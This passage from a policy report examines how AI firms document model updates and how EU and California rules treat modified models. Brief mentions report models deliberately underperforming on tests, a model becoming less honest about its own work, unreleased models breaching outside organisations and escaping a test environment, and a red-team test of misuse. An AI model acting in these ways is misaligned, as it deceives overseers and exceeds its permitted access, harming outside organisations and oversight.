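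- **2 April:** A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental.
- **16 April, day 22:** Google released a "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model, with a six-page card that did not mention outside testers.
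- **28 April, day 34:** Google revised the card to say that third-party testers had taken part, without naming them.
- **27 June, day 94:** Google last updated the card. A longer report appeared at about the same time.
- **29 August:** PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from UK parliamentarians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), British parliamentarians argue that calling a public model "experimental" does not remove the company's obligations. They ask Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model. The published letter lists 63 signatories, while Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put the number at 60.

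In April, Google called the suggestion that it had broken a promise "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In August, it said that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked its models, Gemini 2.5 among them. TIME reported that Google had not given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Both statements can be true if the institute tested the model after release, but those tests could not have informed the decision to launch.

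The critics' case is stronger on the Seoul promise than on the White House pledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough for the White House pledge to apply, since Google advertised the model's lead. But that pledge has no deadline, and Google eventually published a report, so the delay violated the pledge's purpose more clearly than its wording. The Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders is more specific, and Google declined to answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institutes had tested the model. PauseAI similarly accuses Google of violating the spirit of one commitment by publishing late, and of explicitly violating another by staying silent about the role of governments.

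The British government did not publicly side with the critics. In July 2025, in answer to a parliamentary question about the model, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that the card was late and thin either because Google had not finished its safety testing or because it had adopted a policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users. Google said it had tested the model before release, which counts against the first explanation, but outsiders could not check this. The second explanation fits the timing, since Google published the first card with the preview and the longer report after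 the final version.

Google also told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out specialised versions, such as those fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. That worry was reasonable in 2025, but Google has since published separate cards for many versions within a family, including Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash.

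### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch the next day that the model would not get its own card because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

OpenAI could compare GPT-4.1 with its best reasoning models, which were more capable, or with GPT-4o, which many customers would replace with GPT-4.1 and which OpenAI advertised as less capable. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's risks as acceptable, but that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 would get the same rating. OpenAI had already released o1 and o3-mini, but customers did not get o3 and o4-mini until 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1.

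CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that OpenAI cited two texts when asked to clarify its policy. One was its 2023 statement that it would focus safety testing on models more powerful than the industry's frontier. The other was its Preparedness Framework's rule for deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. But OpenAI dated that version of the framework 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 launched. The version in force at launch was the 2023 beta, in which OpenAI promised to evaluate its models often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. OpenAI may have done so for GPT-4.1, but outsiders could not tell without a system card.

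SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, ran the kind of test that a short card might have included. It set up a chatbot as a financial adviser, gave it 11 security rules, and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help, and sometimes made things worse. The testers got better results by writing new instructions based on OpenAI's guidance, which took four to five hours.

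Many businesses were likely to switch models and keep their old instructions, and nobody had warned them that those instructions might protect them less well with the new model. This does not show that OpenAI misapplied its framework, because a financial adviser that strays off topic is very far from causing mass casualties.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. But he preferred that OpenAI openly drop a commitment rather than keep it and not follow it, and he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from one. This criticism seems hard to answer. "Not a frontier model" describes GPT-4.1, but customers can't learn from that phrase that OpenAI has changed which models get a report.

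OpenAI has since documented releases that it could have described in the same way. It published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for two voice models designed to make conversation feel more natural, and a card for its October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The framework's wording has not changed, so OpenAI could stop doing this without breaking a rule.

### A reasoning mode without a new card

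Google DeepMind lists a separate model card for its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reasoning mode, dated 1 August 2025, but none for the Gemini 3 version. When Google launched the February 2026 update to Deep Think, it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's existing evaluations. The 2025 approach was better because a reasoning mode can get much more out of the same weights by working for longer. If Google had a reason for treating the later mode differently, it could have explained it in a short addendum.

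### Gemini 4 and selected users

Google released both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users before the public. When it announced Argon on 30 September 2026, only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it, Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described Google as withholding its most powerful model from the public for now.

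Google released Argon to everyone on 13 October, 13 days after partners got access. On the same day it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post on the model's safety. The model card is also dated 13 October. If it first appeared then, the public documentation was on time for the general release but 13 days late for the partner release.

Carbon followed the same pattern. On 28 October, Google gave the model to some of the cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, which provides access to trusted security organisations. It planned to widen access gradually to other trusted partners while it gathered feedback and improved its safeguards. It also took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release. Google released the model generally on 10 November, again after 13 days. Its list of model cards still had no entry for Carbon on 5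 November, eight days after the first partners got access.

These cases are much easier to defend than the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarians had asked Google to treat a model as deployed when the public can use it, and by that definition Argon was not deployed until 13 October. A few vetted security teams are also unlikely to misuse a model. Google was still changing the safeguards, so a full card on the first day might soon have been out of date.

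Google's own definition is stricter. Version 3.1 of its framework counts any release to an entity outside Google as an external deployment, including a small private one. Google doesn't have to announce that it has used its exemption for trusted testers, so the public cannot tell whether Google had fully assessed Carbon by 28 October or was still working on it. One sentence in the announcement could have made this clear without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

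### The disputed and staged releases compared

The gap in this table is the time between the day users outside the company first had access to the model and the day its first public safety document appeared.

| Release | Label or explanation | Safety document | Gap | Objection | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, 2 February 2025 | Limited to top-tier subscribers at first | System card, 25 February | 23 days | Reporting lagged behind the release | None reported |
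| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Experimental | Six-page card, 16 April | 22 days | Anyone could use it; outside testers unnamed | Tested before release; commitments met |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | Not a frontier model | No system card | No end date | More capable than GPT-4o, which it would replace | Outside the scope of its framework and 2023 pledge |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 12 February 2026 | Mode of an existing model | None for the mode; card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 7 days to the related card | Large gain without new published tests | Existing evaluations applied; extra tests supported launch |
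| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Selected cybersecurity partners | Card dated 13 October | Up to 13 days | Google's definition counts this as external deployment | Public access withheld for safety |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | No card listed by 5 November | At least 8 days | Same as for Argon | Feedback and better safeguards first |

The objection to the Gemini 4 releases follows from the wording of Google's framework, while named critics raised the objections to the other releases. The gap between a model's release and its documentation depends on which dates are used, so anyone citing a gap should give both dates. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 22 days from the experimental release to the first model card, 94 days to the card's last update, and zero if the preview counts as the release.

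None of these cases involves Anthropic, which publishes a system card with each model release. The main disputes over its documents have been about what it tested. Its documentation can lag more for models it uses only internally, such as Model 2.

### What the labels claim

Calling a model "experimental" implies that the company may change or withdraw it soon. A full card could then describe a version that nobody uses a month later, which is a fair reason to write a short card but a weaker reason to write none, because a capable model can do harm in a month. The label can also last indefinitely. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and its index of cards has a footnote to that effect in place of a card.

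Calling a model a "preview" does not settle whether it gets safety documentation. Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card with the preview version. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview, and the *GPT-4.5 system card* reports extensive safety evaluations from before deployment. Both companies can therefore document a model they regard as unfinished, which makes it harder to excuse the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental.

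"Not a frontier model" is the most informative of these labels, because outsiders can partly check it against public benchmarks. The reasoning is that a company has less reason to worry about a model if it has already tested a stronger one and found it acceptable. This holds if the stronger model is also more capable in the dangerous areas and its safeguards are no better than the weaker model's. The first condition can fail when the weaker model is specialised, and the second when it refuses harmful requests less reliably.

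The frontier also advances, so a model that a company can fairly call non-frontier today may be more capable than the frontier models it assessed in full a year or two earlier.

Calling a document an "addendum" implies that most of the earlier card still applies. This suits a small update, since readers don't have to search a long document for the few results that changed. But the company has to be right about what carried over, and readers have to find the earlier card. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its known limitations, acceptable uses and evaluation approach. Readers can't tell from such a reference whether Google DeepMind checked the limitations again.

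### Full cards, addenda and statements

| What a reader wants to know | Full card or report | Addendum | Statement that no new assessment was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier model is the baseline? | Usually, through compared scores | Yes | Sometimes |
| How did the update score on tests of dangerous abilities? | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Did refusals or behaviour change? | Usually | Often | No |
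| Why did the company classify the update this way? | Usually | Sometimes | In a sentence or two |

The best full documents let a reader follow the company's reasoning from a threat to a conclusion. Google's October 2026 safety report on Argon covers threat models and assesses the model against the critical level for each kind of misuse. It also discusses whether the model noticed tests or deliberately underperformed in them, which affects how far the scores can be trusted. Someone classifying the next Gemini 4 update can use the report as a baseline.

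Companies differ in how much they put into a card. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk in Anthropic's Claude 4 card, on pages 88 to 103. Those 16 pages cover one subject, while Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages in total. Length does not prove that the tests were good, but six pages cannot hold enough detail for outsiders to question the tests.

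A full model card can still leave out something important. After Gemini 3's release in late 2025, a critic writing on Mowshowitz's blog was disappointed that Google had not named its external testers. If it had, the testers could have confirmed the basic facts at launch and published more careful reports later. The parliamentarians had made the same complaint three months earlier.

Addenda vary more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, an addendum from November 2025, updates the baseline safety scores for two new versions. It also covers recently added tests that the original GPT-5 card did not include, which measure how models respond to users in a mental health crisis or with an unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In its Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic stated the rule it had applied and the result.

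A bare statement provides the least evidence, but it is better than silence because it commits the company to a claim that others can test. OpenAI's comment on GPT-4.1 let critics compare the claim with the company's marketing. Google's first answer about Deep Think named Gemini 3 Pro as the baseline, which gave The Midas Project enough to ask a follow-up question. In both cases, journalists or campaigners had to ask first. Publishing the same statement with the release would make that unnecessary and create a dated record.

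Records matter because companies revise these documents. Google DeepMind may update a model card from time to time, for example to add evaluations when it improves the model (*Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, 2025). Google's index shows only the latest date. It lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025 and doesn't show the 22 days without a card or the April revision. PauseAI could reconstruct both because the Internet Archive had kept copies. Anyone who may later need to judge a classification should save the card on launch day, or note that there was none.

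## Meeting the European Union's rules on updated models

European rules set deadlines for safety documents on particular models, unlike the companies' own pledges to publish such documents. The documents go to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The EU's AI Act has different rules for changes to AI systems and changes to the general-purpose models inside them, and it is easy to apply the wrong rule to a model update.

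### Substantial modification and AI systems

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk uses or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system has to assess it again. Another company that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties.

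Suppose a software firm uses one of OpenAI's models to build a tool that screens job applications, which is a high-risk use. If the firm later sells the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss, it has changed the tool's purpose and so substantially modified the system, even though the model is the same. If OpenAI makes the model much better at hacking, it has no reason under Article 3(23) to reassess the model, because the article's definition of substantial modification doesn't cover models.

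The EU postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which the member states approved in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The legal scholar Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that they mainly bought time. The delay does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

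### One model through all its updates

The Act has a separate chapter for those providers. Its strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps computers perform). Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

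The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover how long these duties last. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when the large pre-training run starts. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life.

The duties therefore already apply, however small the update. A developer has to assess systemic risk continuously, and the Commission suggests combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

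Like the European Commission, Google groups model versions by their foundational training run. Google uses the grouping to decide which versions can go without an automatic assessment, while the Commission uses it to keep every version under the same legal duties.

The Commission's broad definition leaves some cases unclear:

- **Distilled models.** The Commission mentions distillation as one reason for defining a model broadly, but does not explain what happens if the smaller model has a large pre-training run of its own. If that makes it a separate model, its developer need not count the compute spent on training the larger one. The smaller model could then fall below 10²⁵ FLOP while keeping much of the larger one's skill, although the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk.
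- **Older models.** Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released in the EU before 2 August 2025, and this covers later versions too. If Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, came from the same pre-training run as Opus 4, released in May, it would have the later deadline.
- **Internal models.** The Commission also counts a model as released if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of Anthropic's heavy internal use of Model 2 was essential in this sense.

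### The one-third test for modifying someone else's model

A different rule applies when a company modifies a model that another company developed. The European Commission treats the modifying company as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Orrick, which compared the draft and final guidelines in *EU Commission* (2025), noted that the test applies only to these downstream companies. A developer therefore can't use it to argue that an update to its own model is too small to matter.

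Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. The bank uses 4,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its theoretical peak, and the bank achieves 40% of that on average. One of the Commission's methods is to multiply these four figures:

4,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 7% of the original compute, so the bank does not become a provider. It would have to train at the same rate for almost five months to pass the threshold.

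The result changes if the bank does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the bank has exceeded. The bank would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The legal consequences of the same fine-tuning can therefore depend on whether the original developer discloses its compute or the bank can estimate it.

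The guidelines do not cover a company that modifies the same model repeatedly. If each round counts separately, ten rounds like the bank's would together use more than two-thirds of the original compute, even though no single round reached a third. This is the moving-baseline problem again. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to meet the test.

Customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's own online service may not count as modifiers. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor, and the developer usually keeps that control with such a service. The developer could then be responsible for assessing the change.

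### When a company must update its Model Report

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Code is voluntary, but following it is a straightforward way to show compliance with the AI Act. A developer that does not sign has to show compliance by other means and, the Commission warns, may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to its models.

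The rules on updates are in the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Before releasing a model, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the AI Office. The company explains in the report why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and under what conditions its reasons would no longer hold.

The company must repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Examples include:

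- One of the conditions that the company named in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) change materially, for example through post-training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
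- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The first example is especially useful for judging an update because the company has said in advance what would change its conclusion. The second covers cases that the companies' own tests can miss, such as the new tool in the invented series of updates.

The deadlines depend on what prompted the update. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If something else prompted the update, such as an incident, the company must finish within a reasonable time. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver a report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risks. Under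 these rules, the AI Office would have had at least Google's reasoning when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, even if the public still waited 22 days for a model card.

Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, whether or not any single change seemed important. There are three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
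2. The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

If "model" has the meaning that the Commission gives it, the second exception applies only when the more capable model comes from a different pre-training run. In the invented series, a six-monthly report would be due in week 26 and a more capable update would arrive 28 days later. The company would still have to produce the report, because the update comes from the same pre-training run and is therefore the same model. OpenAI could have used the release of GPT-6.2 Astra as a reason not to update its report on GPT-6 Astra only if the two came from different pre-training runs, which is not clear from their names.

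Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define in advance. These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or wider release. A company could therefore meet this requirement with a fixed rule such as "every doubling of compute", a type of rule that all three companies have dropped from their frameworks. The lighter evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, but their results can show that a full assessment is necessary.

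### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code requires less of a signatory when a model is no more dangerous than one the company has already dealt with. The signatory can skip the six-monthly update and does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators. It also need not publish a summary of its Model Report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It must still assess the model before release.

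The company first has to choose a safe reference model. This can be one that was already on the market when the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. It can also be one that has completed the full process with acceptable risks and whose report the AI Office has received. The company must know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It can then treat the new model as similarly safe for a given risk if three conditions hold:

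1. It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. It knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

An update that made a model worse at resisting jailbreaks, as happened with GPT-6.2, would probably fail the third condition even if every capability score stayed the same.

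The second condition is hard to apply with small tests. If a company compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks and allows no margin for error, the chance that the new model scores no higher on any of them is about one in a thousand. A margin of one standard error raises the chance of passing to about 18%, and a margin of two raises it to about 79%. But on the 200-task tests described earlier, two standard errors is nearly ten points, the same rise that corresponded to a fourfold gain in effective compute. That is too large to call negligible, so a company that wants to use this route needs much larger tests.

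The Code lets companies disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. Each new model can become a reference once it has been through the full process, so minor gains could add up over many models unless the company always compares new models with the first one. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or lose the exemptions that depended on it.

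### How closely OpenAI and Google follow the Code

The wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is often close to the Code's. Google DeepMind borrowed fewer of the Code's rules for its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Code of Practice | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a new assessment is due | Something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks | Same | A material capability gain could undermine that case |
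| Changes named | Capabilities, tendencies, affordances, use, incidents, outdated assessments | Capabilities, use and integrations, incidents | Capabilities |
| Every six months | Updated report, with three exceptions | Decision on whether to update, with similar exceptions | No rule |
| Lighter tests | Required at trigger points set in advance | "May from time to time" run them | Run after post-training |

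OpenAI's version is looser than the Code on small updates. OpenAI considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. Under the Code, any change in capabilities, tendencies or affordances rules out that exception. A model that had become less honest about its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, would not qualify for the exception under the Code but perhaps would under OpenAI's version. However, OpenAI describes the published document as a summary, so the full framework may be stricter.

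Google's second condition is close to the Code's main test, but Google also requires a capability gain. Under the Code, a new tool, a change in behaviour or an incident can each be enough. Google is firmer than OpenAI about running lighter tests.

Google also says it decides whether a model has had a "substantial modification". The AI Act applies this term to systems, so Google's conclusion that a model has not been substantially modified would not determine its duties under the EU's rules for models. Some American states use similar words for models, which may explain Google's choice of term.

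Anthropic sets out its legal commitments in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy's test of whether a model is "significantly more capable" does not determine when Anthropic must update a Model Report.

### What the Code adds to self-certification

The company still decides whether a model update undermines its case for accepting the risks. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and it does not have to tell the office when it decides that its report needs no update. If it wrongly treats a change as immaterial, the AI Office may have only the old report until the next six-monthly deadline.

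The Code does make that decision easier to challenge. The company has to put its reasoning in writing before release and give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The AI Office can then ask which versions the company compared and what the tests showed. Outsiders could ask Google those questions about Deep Think only through a press office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the risk management in the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

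An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 criticised the system for relying on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories included members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. This criticism is especially relevant to small updates, for which the AI Office may not even have a declaration to verify.

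Under the Code, companies therefore still certify themselves, but they do so in a standard form and report to the AI Office, which has legal powers. This is better than relying on a company's private judgement alone, though its value depends on how the AI Office uses those powers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

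The Commission can fine a company for breaking the main rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before it orders changes, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which could help it learn about updates that a company has not reported. Cornelißen put the number of recipients at more than 30, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

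On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two of the most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so at least one EU body had direct evidence about them.

In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the requests followed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily provided documents to be insufficient.

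Uuk reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. A signatory to the Code would have to cover much of this in an updated Model Report, because a serious incident is one of the Code's grounds for an update. The group behind the open letter was still urging the Commission to go beyond information requests, to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

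The Commission is also drafting procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which it can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A company that misclassified an update could therefore have to defend the decision years later, when it may no longer run the model.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the rules apply to models that escape a testing environment. The texts support both answers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

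But the Commission counts development before release as part of a model's life, and it treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, as reportable incidents. If OpenAI later released a model from the same pre-training run, the breach would be part of that model's history. The AI Office's ability to act on the breach may then depend on whether the unreleased and released versions count as the same model.

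## Meeting American state laws on modified models

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law does not define the phrase. Each large developer has to explain in a published framework how it decides which changes count, and the state can seek a fine if the developer does not follow that framework. New York and Illinois have passed related laws that take effect in 2027.

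### Who the California law covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer counts as large, and has further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

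The computing power used for updates counts towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ on a first update. The total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ is still below the threshold. A second update uses 1 × 10²⁵ and brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. The developer now has its first frontier model, so it probably owes a report on a new model, however little the second update changed. Because the total never resets, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into small steps.

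The law seems not to cover a customer that fine-tunes someone else's model, because a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to meet the threshold. Distilled models are harder to classify. The definition does not mention the compute used to train the larger model, so a developer could argue that a distilled model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The Carnegie Endowment makes the broader point that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the threshold.

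### The report for a modified model

A developer must publish its transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys the model. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise the following:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators took part
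- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements

A system card that contains this information is enough, so a company that publishes a full card with every release can comply without deciding whether a modification was substantial. The company needs to make that decision when it wants to publish less.

The law requires large developers to publish assessments but does not prescribe any particular test. If a company's framework does not call for a new assessment of an updated model, its report could arguably summarise the old one.

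The deadline is stricter than anything in the voluntary pledges, and calling a model "experimental" does not remove it. However, a release does not count as a deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders on 28 October 2026 to help them and to gather feedback. If Carbon exceeds 10²⁶ operations, a report was due that day if Google mainly wanted the defenders to use the model, but could wait until the general release if Google mainly wanted them to evaluate it.

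### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

The definitions in the main part of California's SB 53 do not include "substantially modified." A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has been modified enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to explain how they decide which models qualify, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

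California is unlikely to define modification soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the list does not include modification. The act gives no agency an express power to interpret the phrase, so a court would probably give the first authoritative reading. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

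### The legal force of a published framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that companies wrote their safety frameworks as voluntary promises, but legislators increasingly use them to hold companies to account. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Gallagher doubts that it deters anyone, noting that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

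A company may face less legal risk if its commitments are vague. Suppose two companies each release an update with 4.1 times the effective compute of their last assessed model, and neither publishes a report. One promised in its statutory framework to report at every fourfold rise, and the other promised to report when it judges a change to be significant. The Attorney General could prove the first company's breach from that company's own measurements. To prove a breach by the second, the state would probably have to show that the company never judged whether the change was significant, or that its judgement was indefensible.

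The act protects some mistaken statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework. If Anthropic's first policy had been a statutory framework, finishing a round of evaluations three days late would have been a violation, though the penalty would presumably have been small.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows how exposed a number can leave a company. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar release today would give the state two figures to compare.

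A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant framework, so leaving out the modification test would be risky. But the Assembly committee pointed out that the bill does not prescribe specific standards for what developers disclose, so a general sentence about the test might be enough.

A company can also loosen its test, but if the change to its framework is material, it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let the company release an update under the looser test before publishing the new framework. The state could reply that the company must comply with the framework it has published, which seems the better reading.

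Outsiders have few ways of discovering a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law secures "disclosure of intent" but not verified compliance. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex fits the prediction, since it came from a watchdog group that had read the system card.

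Critics would find it harder to challenge an update released without a card. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years, but not to record a decision that no document was necessary. Whistleblowers could provide some of the missing information, but the law's main protection for them covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include an engineer who trained the update.

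### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

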